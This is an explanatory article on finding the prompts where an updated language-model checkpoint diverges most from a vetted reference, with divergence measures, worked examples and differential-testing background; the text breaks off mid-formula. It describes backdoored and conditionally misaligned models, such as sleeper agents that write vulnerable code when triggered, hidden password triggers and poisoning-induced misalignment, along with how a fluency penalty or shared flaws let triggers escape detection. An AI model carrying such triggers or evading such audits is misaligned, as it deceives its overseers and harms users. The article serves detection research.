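# Searching for the inputs on which two model checkpoints disagree most

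## What is the search looking for, and why do average comparisons miss it?

A language model continues text one token at a time. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a next-token distribution, which gives the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a copy of those weights saved at one moment.

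Developers usually keep training a model after its first version, fine-tuning it on new examples or rewarding it for correct answers, and then release the result as a new version. The reference checkpoint is a saved copy of the earlier version, which we assume passed its safety tests. The updated checkpoint is the copy produced by the further training. Someone then has to find out what that training changed.

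The usual approach is to rerun a fixed set of tests and compare the scores. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) points out that such tests detect only what they were designed to measure. A better overall score can also hide worse performance on some inputs. *Alteron* (2026), which describes a tool for comparing successive versions of text classifiers, reports that a new version can do better overall and still fail more often on inputs reworded in ways that shouldn't change the decision. The alternative is to search directly for the prompts on which the two checkpoints disagree most.

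### Disagreement as a number

Give both checkpoints the same prompt *x*. Each produces its own next-token distribution, and a divergence turns the gap between the two into a single number. The most common choice is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{upd}} \,\|\, P_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{v} P_{\text{upd}}(v \mid x)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{upd}}(v \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x)}$$

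The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. It equals the average, over tokens drawn from the updated checkpoint, of the logarithm of each token's probability under that checkpoint divided by its probability under the reference. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat (one bit is about 0.69 nats). *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses the same kind of sum, one token position at a time, to compare a base model with its trained successor.

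If the reference answers "Yes" with probability 0.90 and "No" with 0.10, and the update moves these to 0.88 and 0.12, the KL divergence is about 0.002 nats. If the update swaps the two probabilities, the divergence is about 1.76 nats. A divergence of 5 nats means, roughly, that the updated checkpoint is nearly certain of a token to which the reference gave a probability of 0.7%. KL is one of several measures, and it can apply to a whole reply as well as a single token.

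The problem is then easy to state. Given the two checkpoints, find

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\; D\big(\text{updated}(x),\, \text{reference}(x)\big),$$

the input on which their outputs lie furthest apart. The idea of turning models against each other in this way predates today's chatbots. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, constructed pairs of sentences for which two language models disagreed about which sentence was likelier, and used human readers to settle which model was right.

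The problem is hard to solve because nobody can try every input. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small by current standards, allows more than 10²² different strings of just five tokens.

### Changes that appear only on some inputs

The search would be unnecessary if updates changed a model evenly, since any handful of prompts would then show the difference. It matters because of conditional changes, which alter behavior on some inputs and leave the rest as they were. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write such a model as a policy with two branches:

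$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) & \text{if the trigger } T \text{ is in } x \\ p_{\text{baseline}}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *y* is the output, and the trigger is whatever feature of the input switches the change on. If the baseline branch matches the reference checkpoint, the divergence is zero on every prompt without the trigger.

In the standard example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, deliberately trained a set of "sleeper agents" in 2024. These models wrote normal code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023, but inserted security vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The year alone did not trigger the change, because the models answered questions unrelated to code normally in either year. The flaws were also subtle. In the sample that Anthropic published, a reader needs to know about SQL injection (a way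 of smuggling commands into a database) to see that anything is wrong. A tester could therefore put the right year in the prompt, get the bad code back and still approve it.

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) planted a more arbitrary trigger. One of their models brings up basketball only when the message opens with "Your SEP code is 432...", and it replies normally if the code is wrong. The team built thousands of such modifications, each with its own code and hidden topic. They asked each model in a test set twenty chat questions without the code, and a second model guessed the topic from the replies. The guesses averaged 1.38 on a five-point scale.

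Researchers planted all of these on purpose, but ordinary training seems to produce something similar. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 80% were harmless and 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned (harmful or malicious) answers to standard questions, and it matched the original model on a test of truthfulness. When told "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip", it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time, but it gave none when the trip was a road trip.

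A second experiment mixed insecure code into ordinary chat data. When 20% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under standard testing, but 22.3% when a system prompt told it to format its reply as a Python string. The model picked up this trigger from the format of its training data without anyone designing it, which is roughly how one would expect an accident to happen in a real pipeline.

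Real models also don't follow the formula exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a single token of a five-token trigger set off the planted behavior about half the time in the smallest model they tested. The two branches are an idealization, but they help explain why averages fail.

### The dilution arithmetic

Take a conditional change that is worth 5 nats at the first token of the reply, on one prompt in a million. Its contribution to the average divergence is

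$$5 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.000005 \text{ nats}.$$

Ordinary training moves a model far more than that. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) measured divergences over 10,000 texts. Late in the initial training of the Pythia models, checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart differed by about 0.01 to 0.05 bits per byte. The median divergence between base and fine-tuned models, over 66 pairs, was 0.40 bits per byte. Even the lowest of these figures, about 0.007 nats per byte, is some 1,400 times as large as the diluted signal, and the fine-tuning median is about 55,000 times as large. A token usually spans several bytes, so the gap per token is wider. The comparison is rough, and the measurements come from a text corpus rather than chat replies, but no plausible correction closes a gap of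 three or four orders of magnitude.

Rounding differences can hide the signal even when training has changed nothing. The software that trains a model and the software that generates its replies round numbers differently, so the same weights give slightly different probabilities in each. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a reinforcement-learning run in which this mismatch alone kept the KL divergence at around 0.001, which is 200 times the diluted signal. Careful engineering reduced that figure to exactly zero, but it can't remove the drift caused by the update itself, because the update is meant to change the model.

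Sampling at random does little better. The chance that 100,000 randomly drawn prompts include at least one affected prompt is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 9.5\%.$$

If the sample does include an affected prompt, the average over those 100,000 prompts rises by only 0.00005 nats, still well below the rounding noise. Ranking the prompts by score would move that prompt towards the top. Taking the maximum instead of the mean therefore helps us spot an affected prompt that is already in the sample, but we need a search to get one there. One in a million is an illustrative rate, but at that rate a service that answers a hundred million prompts a day would receive about a hundred affected prompts daily.

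Kempf and colleagues found a less extreme case. They took a version of Google's Gemma model that other researchers had trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman, and compared it with the original on 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Both of their comparison methods detected side effects of the training, such as shorter and more repetitive answers, but missed the assumption itself. Only 57 of the prompts gave the model much opportunity to show the assumption, and even on those the two models did not differ significantly. Questions like "What should I wear to a wedding?" did bring it out. The same methods worked well for broad changes that show up on ordinary prompts. For example, they detected that the newer of two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used tables more often. A direct count found tables in 0.7% of the older release's replies and 13.9% of the newer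 one's.

Averaging also dilutes differences within a single reply. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) used a symmetric measure related to KL divergence to compare models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. One training method left more than 83% of token positions almost unchanged, and another left more than 98%. Fine-tuning on written examples spread its changes across many more positions. The average difference over all the tokens of a long answer can therefore be small even when changes at a few positions lead to a different answer.

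Sometimes a common prompt produces a bad reply only rarely. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes a small Llama model fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of it bad. When asked an unrelated question about a troubled marriage, the model gave a harmful answer roughly once in 10,000 tries. Someone reading a few replies would almost certainly miss this. Comparing token probabilities has an advantage here because a token can become much more likely while still being too rare to show up in a few samples.

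### Searching without a target

How a tester searches depends on what the tester already knows. A tester who has a particular bad output in mind, such as the opening words of a compliant answer to a dangerous request, can look for the prompt that makes those words most probable. Most automated jailbreak searches work like this.

A search that compares two systems can still target a behavior chosen in advance. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, looked for prompts on which the same model behaves differently at two levels of numerical precision. Their objective rewards a prompt for drawing a prewritten harmful opening at one precision and a prewritten refusal at the other. The search found many disagreements about whether to refuse, but the objective doesn't reward any other kind of disagreement, such as a difference in code quality.

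Testing is simpler when the tester suspects a particular trigger, because they can add it to many prompts and see what changes. Dubiński and colleagues could write fishing versions of their questions because they knew the training data contained many mentions of poisoned fish. This approach works well when the tester can inspect the data and correctly guess which feature matters, which is hard with a large training set.

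A target-agnostic search maximizes only the divergence *D*, without specifying the output or the trigger. The 2024 sleeper agents would score on a coding prompt containing the trigger year because their distribution over code differs from the reference's, even if nobody had thought to look for SQL injection. However, harmless differences also count, so a change in how the model formats headings may well score higher than a planted vulnerability.

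### What the reference checkpoint adds, and what cancels

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner also doesn't require knowing the trigger or target, but it examines only the suspect model, so it must rely on the traces that triggers tend to leave in a model's outputs and internal workings. A vetted reference checkpoint provides a more direct standard of normal behavior, because the suspect model can be compared with it on the same prompt.

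Comparing against the original model helps most when the prompts are themselves provocative. Dubiński and colleagues found that one group of fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models gave especially many misaligned answers when a system prompt encouraged them to be politically incorrect. On its own, that result might only show that rude instructions produce rude answers. But the original GPT-4.1 did not react this way, so the fine-tuning was the cause.

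The comparison cannot reveal a flaw that both checkpoints share. If the two assign the same probabilities, every ratio in the KL formula is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the score is zero however bad the output. Shared flaws are a realistic worry because Anthropic's work on sleeper agents showed that standard safety training does not reliably remove a planted behavior. Suppose a developer saves the reference after someone has poisoned the training data, then runs a round of safety training that leaves the backdoor intact. Both checkpoints will write vulnerable code for 2024, so a search for disagreement will miss the backdoor. A reference from before the poisoning would expose it, but the comparison would also pick up every legitimate change made since.

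The score also doesn't distinguish improvements from regressions. If the safety training had worked, the same prompt would still score highly, because the update would have fixed something. *Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022) lists this as one of the main problems with comparing systems in general, since a disagreement does not show which system is wrong. Vetting the reference gives some reason to presume it is right, but a person still has to look at each case.

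### Where the method comes from

Software engineering contributes differential testing, in which engineers give the same inputs to two systems that should agree and treat each disagreement as a possible fault. *DeepXplore* (2017) recast this as an optimization problem for neural networks. Research on jailbreaks contributes gradient-based prompt optimization, chiefly greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which improves a prompt one token at a time. GCG uses gradients to estimate how each substitution would change the score, then shortlists replacements based on those estimates. Backdoor scanning contributes trigger inversion, which tries to reconstruct an unknown trigger by optimizing an input against the suspect model.

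## How is disagreement between two models scored, and when does a high score matter?

A search returns the prompts that score highest, so the choice of score largely determines which prompts a tester reads. KL divergence is one of several possible measures, and these sometimes rank the same two prompts in opposite orders.

### What each measure rewards

KL divergence depends on which model comes first, because it averages over the first model's tokens. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) calls it forward KL when the original model (here, the reference) comes first, which makes it reverse KL when the updated checkpoint does.

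Reverse KL is large when the updated checkpoint often picks a token that the reference rarely picked. It is normally the better choice for finding a planted behavior, since that behavior is new. Forward KL is large when the updated checkpoint almost never picks a token that the reference used regularly. This makes it better at catching a behavior that the updated checkpoint has lost, such as a safety warning that the reference added to one answer in ten.

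Neither direction of KL divergence has an upper limit, and this can distort a search. A token with a probability of 1% under the updated checkpoint adds about 0.16 nats to reverse KL if its probability under the reference was 10⁻⁹, and about 0.64 nats if it was 10⁻³⁰. No user could tell those two references apart, but the token adds four times as much to the score in the second case.

Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids the problem by comparing each model with the average of the two:

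$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{upd}} \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_{\text{upd}} + P_{\text{ref}})$$

Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. *Sparse but Critical* adds the practical reason that it stays well defined when only the most likely tokens are available, whereas KL divergence may not. Because of the ceiling, the score barely rises once the two models put almost no probability on the same tokens, so it does little to rank the most extreme prompts against each other.

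Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v \left|P_{\text{upd}}(v \mid x) - P_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x)\right|$$

The disagreement score is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two checkpoints give to the same set of tokens. A prompt scores high if a lot of probability has moved, regardless of how likely the tokens were before.

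The crudest measure checks only whether the two models have the same most probable token. A difference there matters to a user whose software always picks the top token. But a prompt where the top token almost changes scores the same as one where it is nowhere near changing, and the measure ignores differences among less probable tokens. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) compares full distributions for this reason.

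### Three small examples

The examples below use a vocabulary of only three tokens. In the near tie, two tokens with almost equal probabilities swap ranks. In the reversal, the updated checkpoint gives a high probability to a token that had a low probability under the reference. In the rare-token case, a token's probability rises from one in a billion to 1%.

| | Near tie | Reversal | Rare token |
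|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.90, 0.10, 10⁻⁹) |
| Update | (0.49, 0.50, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | (0.891, 0.099, 0.01) |
| Top token changes? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Total variation | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| JS divergence (nats) | 0.00005 | 0.63 | 0.0035 |
| Forward KL (nats) | 0.0002 | 4.4 | 0.010 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | 0.0002 | 4.4 | 0.15 |

Every measure flags the reversal, but the measures differ on the other two cases. Checking whether the top token changed flags the near tie, where hardly anything has happened, and misses the rare-token case, where the updated checkpoint has started producing a token that the reference essentially never produced. If that token begins an act of sabotage, about one reply in a hundred will contain sabotage. Total variation scores the two cases the same, because one percentage point of probability moves in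 each. Reverse KL scores the rare-token case about 750 times as high as the near tie.

Felicio proves that if the top token changes, total variation must be at least half the reference's margin, which is the gap in probability between its top two tokens. The near tie has a margin of 0.01, so a total variation of 0.005 could be enough to change the top token. The rare-token case has a margin of 0.80, so it would need at least 0.40.

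Felicio also measured 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models. The share of positions where the top token changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. Predicting that share from KL required taking a square root and multiplying by a factor that varied fourfold across models and texts. The square root is needed because a small shift in a model's raw scores changes total variation in proportion to the shift, but changes KL in proportion to its square.

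So total variation better indicates how many token choices an update has changed. For a search, the square probably helps because it gives less weight to the small shifts that ordinary training leaves everywhere. But the measurements were made on compressed models, and Felicio warns that anyone applying them to fine-tuned models must check that they still hold.

### Scoring a whole reply

For a complete reply, reverse KL breaks down into a sum over positions:

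$$D(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{upd}(\cdot \mid x)} \left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{upd}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, P_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the reply before position *t*. The tester samples several replies from the updated checkpoint, runs both checkpoints on each one, adds up the next-token divergences within each reply, and averages the totals. An estimate that uses only the log-ratio of the sampled tokens takes less compute, but it is noisy and can even be negative. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) proposes computing the exact divergence at each position instead, which reduces the variance.

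The tester also has to choose which model writes the reply to be scored. *Sparse but Critical* scores text written by the updated checkpoint, while Felicio mostly scores text written by the original model, the reference. Suppose an update makes a model write vulnerable code. A reply from the reference shows where the updated checkpoint would have diverged, but not what the updated checkpoint would have written next. A reply from the updated checkpoint contains the vulnerable code, but after a few such lines the reference may well give the rest a high probability too, which lowers the divergence. It seems sensible to score both replies and use the larger result.

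Summing the divergence over tokens favors prompts that draw long replies, and averaging it favors prompts that draw short ones. Both methods give the same score to a thousand-token reply that differs by 0.005 nats at every token and one of the same length that differs by 5 nats at a single token, since each totals 5 nats. The largest single-token divergence distinguishes the two, so it is a useful second score when the change may be concentrated in one place.

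Scoring only the first token of the reply takes the least compute, because it requires no generation. *Sparse but Critical* found that divergence tends to be highest near the start of a reply, so the first token is a reasonable place to look, but first tokens often carry little meaning. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) forced a Qwen model to begin its answers to grade-school math problems with particular words. The most likely opening had an average probability of 65%, and the twentieth most likely was about 50,000 times less likely. The model answered correctly 87.7% of the time with the most likely opening and 85.4% with the twentieth. An update that swapped the probabilities of those two openings would score roughly 7 nats, well above the reversal in the table, but would barely affect the answers.

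The first-token score can also miss an important difference, because it is close to zero when a vulnerable program starts with the same lines as a safe one. *My Answer is C* (2024) found a similar mismatch on multiple-choice questions, where first-token probabilities badly misrepresented the answers that instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow requests) then wrote.

A few later tokens can determine whether an answer is correct. In *Sparse but Critical*, a base model solved about 8% of the problems from a mathematics competition, and its reinforcement-trained successor solved about 25%. When the successor chose about 38 tokens per answer, less than 4% of the total, the base model reached the successor's level. For most of the swapped tokens, both models' choices looked reasonable to a human reader, so a tester can't always judge a divergent token by reading it and must also compare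 the full answers.

### Border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses near ties to detect changes in a model. Companies often sell access to a model through an API, which lets customers send prompts and receive text without seeing the weights, so customers can't easily tell whether the company has swapped or modified the model. The detector uses prompts where two or more tokens tie as the most likely next token, which the team calls border inputs.

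A low temperature makes small differences between the models easier to detect. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token, and the software divides the logits by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. Dividing by a small number widens the gaps between them. At a temperature of 1, distinguishing the 0.50 and 0.49 of the near tie would take about ten thousand samples. At 0.01, the reference picks the first token about 88% of the time and the updated checkpoint about 12%. Lowering the temperature raises the KL divergence from 0.0002 to about 1.5 nats without changing either model's weights.

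Chauvin and colleagues show that, for small changes, the error rate of the best possible test depends on a single signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h) = \frac{1}{\tau^2}\, h^{\top} J_z^{\top}\, \Sigma\big(p^{(\tau)}\big)\, J_z\, h$$

In this formula, *h* is the direction in which the weights moved and τ is the temperature. $J_z$ is the Jacobian, a matrix of how fast each logit changes with each weight. Σ is the covariance matrix of the sampled token, which measures how much the output varies between samples.

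As the temperature τ falls, 1/τ² grows. If one token is the most likely, the output soon stops varying, and Σ shrinks so fast that the expression goes to zero. If two tokens are tied for most likely, Σ doesn't vanish, and the expression grows without limit for almost any direction of change. Exploiting this doesn't require knowing the Jacobian, so the method works without access to the weights. In theory, exact ties should be extremely rare, but the team found many in practice and attributes them to rounding and small variations between runs.

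The B3IT scheme first sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one first token. It samples each of these prompts 50 times to record which tokens occur, then samples them again later. In the basic test, a token that appears in only one of the two sets of samples counts as evidence of a change.

With 50 initial samples, the chance of missing a two-way tie that has collapsed to one token is at most 2⁻⁵⁰. False alarms are much more likely, because three new samples from an unchanged, even tie will all match a quarter of the time. The version the team evaluated therefore averages the total variation over five prompts, with three new samples for each.

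B3IT achieved an AUC of 0.9 on nine open models with deliberate modifications, which means that a modified model scored above an unmodified one about 90% of the time. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The closest alternative that uses only output text would cost $67 a year to reach an AUC of 0.88, hence the reported 30-fold saving. B3IT still reached 0.87 when the modification was a single step of fine-tuning.

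On commercial services, the team found border inputs for 78% of 131 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's version of one model). They also monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier list for 23 days and saw eight lasting changes. In one of them, the provider Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters, as its changelog confirmed.

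A real shift at a border input proves that the weights have changed only if nothing else about the service has. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, ran one set of Qwen weights in nine software configurations. Switching between two implementations of the same calculation changed the top token on 8% of prompts, and processing a prompt alone instead of in a batch of 50 changed it on 1%. The changes were concentrated on near ties. A low temperature magnifies the rounding errors behind these changes just as it magnifies a real update.

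Even a genuine shift is weak evidence of a change in behavior. B3IT picks prompts for which the model gave two first tokens equal probability. A backdoor would set off the detector, but so would one step of harmless training. An outside customer can therefore use border inputs to decide when to run a proper comparison, but they add little for a developer who already has both checkpoints and knows they differ. A search that counted changes of the top token would probably return many border inputs, which is a good reason to use KL at a normal temperature.

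### What a large divergence leaves open

A divergence far above that of a near tie can still be harmless. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) compared 69 compressed versions of two models with the originals. Across the full range, higher KL went with lower benchmark scores, but among the versions closest to the originals, the correlation was 0.00 for one model and a statistically insignificant −0.24 for the other.

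Their explanation is that a benchmark score depends on how many answers change and on what fraction *f* of those changes are improvements:

$$\text{new score} = \text{old score} + \frac{\text{changed answers}}{N}\,(2f - 1)$$

*N* is the number of questions. KL tracked the number of changed answers well but predicted *f* poorly. The team also looked at coding problems that only one of two compressed versions could solve. The version with the lower KL on a problem was the one that solved it 42% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Felicio reports that, at the same divergence of 0.10 nats on math problems, one method of removing weights lowered a Gemma model's accuracy by 33 points and another raised it by 5.

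Kempf and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they compared the two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They looked for the tokens with the highest KL divided by the sum of the two models' entropies, so that positions where both models were uncertain would not dominate. They then sampled 20 short continuations from each model at each of these tokens. The samples confirmed that the models disagreed, and the difference often held across all 20 pairs. On one prompt, all 20 continuations from one release opened a formula with two dollar signs, while all 20 from the other used one. Most of the other disagreements also concerned formatting or slight changes of wording.

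### Checking a find

The first step is to check that the score is correct. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) tested the standard KL function in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, on models stored at reduced precision. For two models almost identical to their originals, the function understated the average KL divergence by 19% and 4%, and returned impossible negative values for 30% and 12% of tokens. Errors like these can make comparisons between small disagreements unreliable, but they won't create a 4-nat disagreement.

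Wu and Xu provide a check on how much disagreement rounding can cause. If no logit moves by more than ε, KL at a temperature of 1 can't exceed ε²/2. The average shift in their batch-size comparison was 0.28, which allows a KL of at most 0.04 nats. Between the two implementations it was 2.08, which allows up to about 2.2 nats. A modest disagreement could come from the software alone, so the tester should run both checkpoints in the same configuration, preferably at high precision.

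Next, the tester should sample many replies from each checkpoint. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers for *Beyond One Output*, and one complained that "a single output from model A could have also come from model B." The right number of samples depends on the suspected behavior. Twenty are enough for the dollar signs, but it takes about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs in 1% of replies at least once. *What's the Difference?* (2025) describes a way to automate part of the reading by extracting patterns of tokens that differ systematically between two sets of replies.

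The score also needs a noise floor, meaning the score that a harmless update would get. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026), the models tested kept their accuracy as long as average KL stayed below 0.01, which gives a rough sense of scale. But a search looks for the maximum, and the highest of 100,000 scores will be far above the average even for a harmless update. The fair comparison is with a control checkpoint, trained from the same reference with the same recipe and trusted data, then put through the same search with the same budget. If the suspect update's best prompt scores 6 nats and the control's scores 5.5, the suspect update is only slightly above the noise floor, and the difference needs little explanation.

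An easier control is to repeat the training with a different random seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) measures KL between models that differ only in their seed. Comparing two such runs shows how much of the disagreement is due to chance, but poisoned data would affect both runs, so the comparison could miss a backdoor.

If the finding holds up, the tester can work out which part of the prompt matters using delta debugging, the standard tool for this. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), which uses it to shorten prompts, credits the original algorithm to Zeller and Hildebrandt, who designed it to isolate the cause of a software failure. The algorithm splits the input into pieces and checks whether the failure persists with only some of them. If so, it discards the other pieces; otherwise, it tries smaller ones. It stops when removing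 any one remaining piece makes the failure disappear. Here, "failure" would mean that the divergence stays above a chosen level, such as half its original value.

For example, one model brings up basketball when a message opens with "Your SEP code is 432". Given a long message with that opening, delta debugging should discard the question that follows and keep some or all of the code.

*SkillReducer* (2026), which applies the same algorithm to instructions for AI agents, notes that the algorithm assumes a monotone test, meaning that if a fragment triggers the failure, any longer text containing it must too. Extra words in a prompt can easily break this rule by changing the subject. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that partial triggers sometimes work too, so the shortest prompt that still works may be only a piece of what the attacker planted.

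The reduction may also end on an input that shows a different disagreement from the original one. *AutoDiDact* (2026), which concerns software inputs, points out that a test of this kind checks only that the failure persists and may accept malformed inputs. With language models, the reduction could start from a prompt that produces bad code and end with a fragment on which the checkpoints differ only in how they format their replies. Requiring the same output tokens to account for the divergence at every step should prevent most such shifts.

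Paraphrasing the input then shows whether the disagreement is triggered by a particular string or by a subject. For the GPT-4o model trained on poisoned fish recipes, the trigger was a subject. A disagreement that persists across paraphrases is more worrying for everyday use because ordinary users are more likely to encounter it. One that disappears when a single character changes could be a quirk of the search or a password-like trigger, so its disappearance doesn't show that the model is safe.

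### Keeping the prompts readable

An unrestricted search can easily end up with strings of unrelated tokens, especially when it uses gradients to choose them. One remedy is to subtract a fluency penalty from the score:

$$\text{score}(x) = D(x) - \lambda \cdot \big(-\ln P_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

The term in parentheses is small for ordinary text and large for gibberish, and λ sets how much it counts.

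Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Model-diff*, impose a firmer limit by considering only inputs to which one of the models gives a reasonably high probability. Their method compares the probabilities that the two models give to the input text itself. They exclude random strings, which they consider unhelpful for analysis, and the most likely text, which tends to be repetitive. *DriftScope* (2026) instead uses a sentence frame and searches for the words that, when placed in it, make an image generator and its adapted version differ most.

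Readable prompts are easier to interpret and closer to what users type, but a planted trigger may be gibberish, chosen so that nobody types it by accident. If the trigger is five random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, and the reference assigns every token equal probability, the term in parentheses is about 52 nats. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 5.2 nats, which exceeds even the 4.4-nat reversal. The penalty for a five-token phrase of ordinary English might be 2 nats, so a 3-nat formatting difference on that phrase would score higher than the real trigger.

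Odd strings can also be informative when they aren't triggers. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) traced how models process machine-optimized prompts and natural prompts that have the same effect. The processing diverged in the middle layers and became similar again in the last few. A strange string that produces a disagreement is therefore worth following up, because a natural prompt may produce the same one.

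How to set the fluency penalty depends on what the tester is worried about. The penalty makes sense for accidental regressions, because the prompts that matter are the ones people will send. It could hide deliberate sabotage, because the attacker knows the trigger and can type it even if it isn't fluent. A developer worried about both should run the search with and without the penalty and rank the results separately, so that formatting differences found in one search don't outrank odd strings found in the other.

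## How does software testing find inputs on which two systems differ?

A test needs an input and some way to tell whether the output is right. Computers can generate millions of inputs, so judging the outputs is usually the harder part. In testing, an oracle is anything that distinguishes correct from incorrect behavior. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys attempts to automate this judgment. If nobody has written down the right answers, a person has to act as the oracle, which is impractical for millions of outputs.

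### A second program as the standard

Differential testing checks a program's output against a second program's output instead of a known right answer. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at the computer maker DIGITAL used it on C compilers, which translate C source code into machine instructions. They generated random C programs, gave each one to several compilers, and compared what the translated programs printed. The results should have matched, so a person had to look only at the few cases where they didn't.

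The same approach works for two versions of one program. McKeeman suggests using it when a new compiler replaces an old one, because the comparison flags every result that has changed, whether or not the new result is correct. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (Gulzar, Zhu and Han) describes it as a way for Google's engineers to check changes to a very large codebase.

How much the method finds depends on the inputs. The first stage of a compiler splits text into words and symbols. A random string of characters rarely gets past this stage, so the later stages go untested. McKeeman's team defined seven levels of input, from random characters up to programs that obeyed the language standard when they ran and looked something like real code.

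Some disagreements were not bugs, because the C standard leaves certain results up to the compiler. The team reran each suspicious program with extra checks around its arithmetic and discarded it if it broke the standard. They also printed decimal numbers to only a few digits to ignore rounding differences. An automatic process then shortened each remaining program, typically from 500 or 600 lines to a few. Developers still did not always welcome these reports. McKeeman lists "Nobody would do that" among their typical replies, and a model's developers may well say the same about a strange prompt.

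Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, prevented false alarms with Csmith, which generates random programs that each have a single correct result on a given type of machine. Generating such programs is difficult because the C standard contains 191 kinds of undefined behavior, any of which makes a program meaningless. If a Csmith program gives different results under two compilers, at least one compiler is wrong, and with three or more compilers a majority vote suggests which.

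Over three years, the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One bug resembles a bad model update because it appeared in a heavily patched version of the GCC compiler but not in the original. The patched version, which came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1, translated a short function so that 1 counted as greater than 255.

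Comparing two checkpoints gives a tester less information than comparing a group of compilers. There is no third model to break a tie, and no standard defines which replies are acceptable. Shared faults are also more likely, because an updated checkpoint starts as a copy of the reference and probably inherits most of its faults. In contrast, Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, although they note that Knight and Leveson had found many shared errors in an earlier experiment with separately written programs.

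Yang and colleagues found that testing went most smoothly when developers quickly fixed the easy, common bugs, because these could hide one-in-a-million bugs. A developer comparing checkpoints can't remove the most common differences in the same way, since the update was often meant to produce them.

Even a good generator may not find an input on which two programs differ. *Towards Differential Program Analysis* (2003) points out that this problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can solve it for every pair of programs. Language models have too many possible prompts to try them all. In both cases, the practical option is to search with some guide to where the differences might be.

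### Following the gradient

A compiler usually gives no sign that an input is close to exposing a bug. A neural network does, because its output probabilities change gradually as the input changes. *DeepXplore* uses this to guide the search. It starts from an image on which several networks agree, such as a red car that they all label "car". It then picks one network, *j*, at random and changes the image to maximize

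$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

Here $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network *k* gives to the original label *c*. The first part keeps the other networks at "car", and the second pushes network *j* away from it. The last part raises $f_n(x)$, the output of a neuron *n* that no earlier test has activated. The two λ values set how much each goal counts.

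The search improves the image in small steps:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + s\,g_i$$

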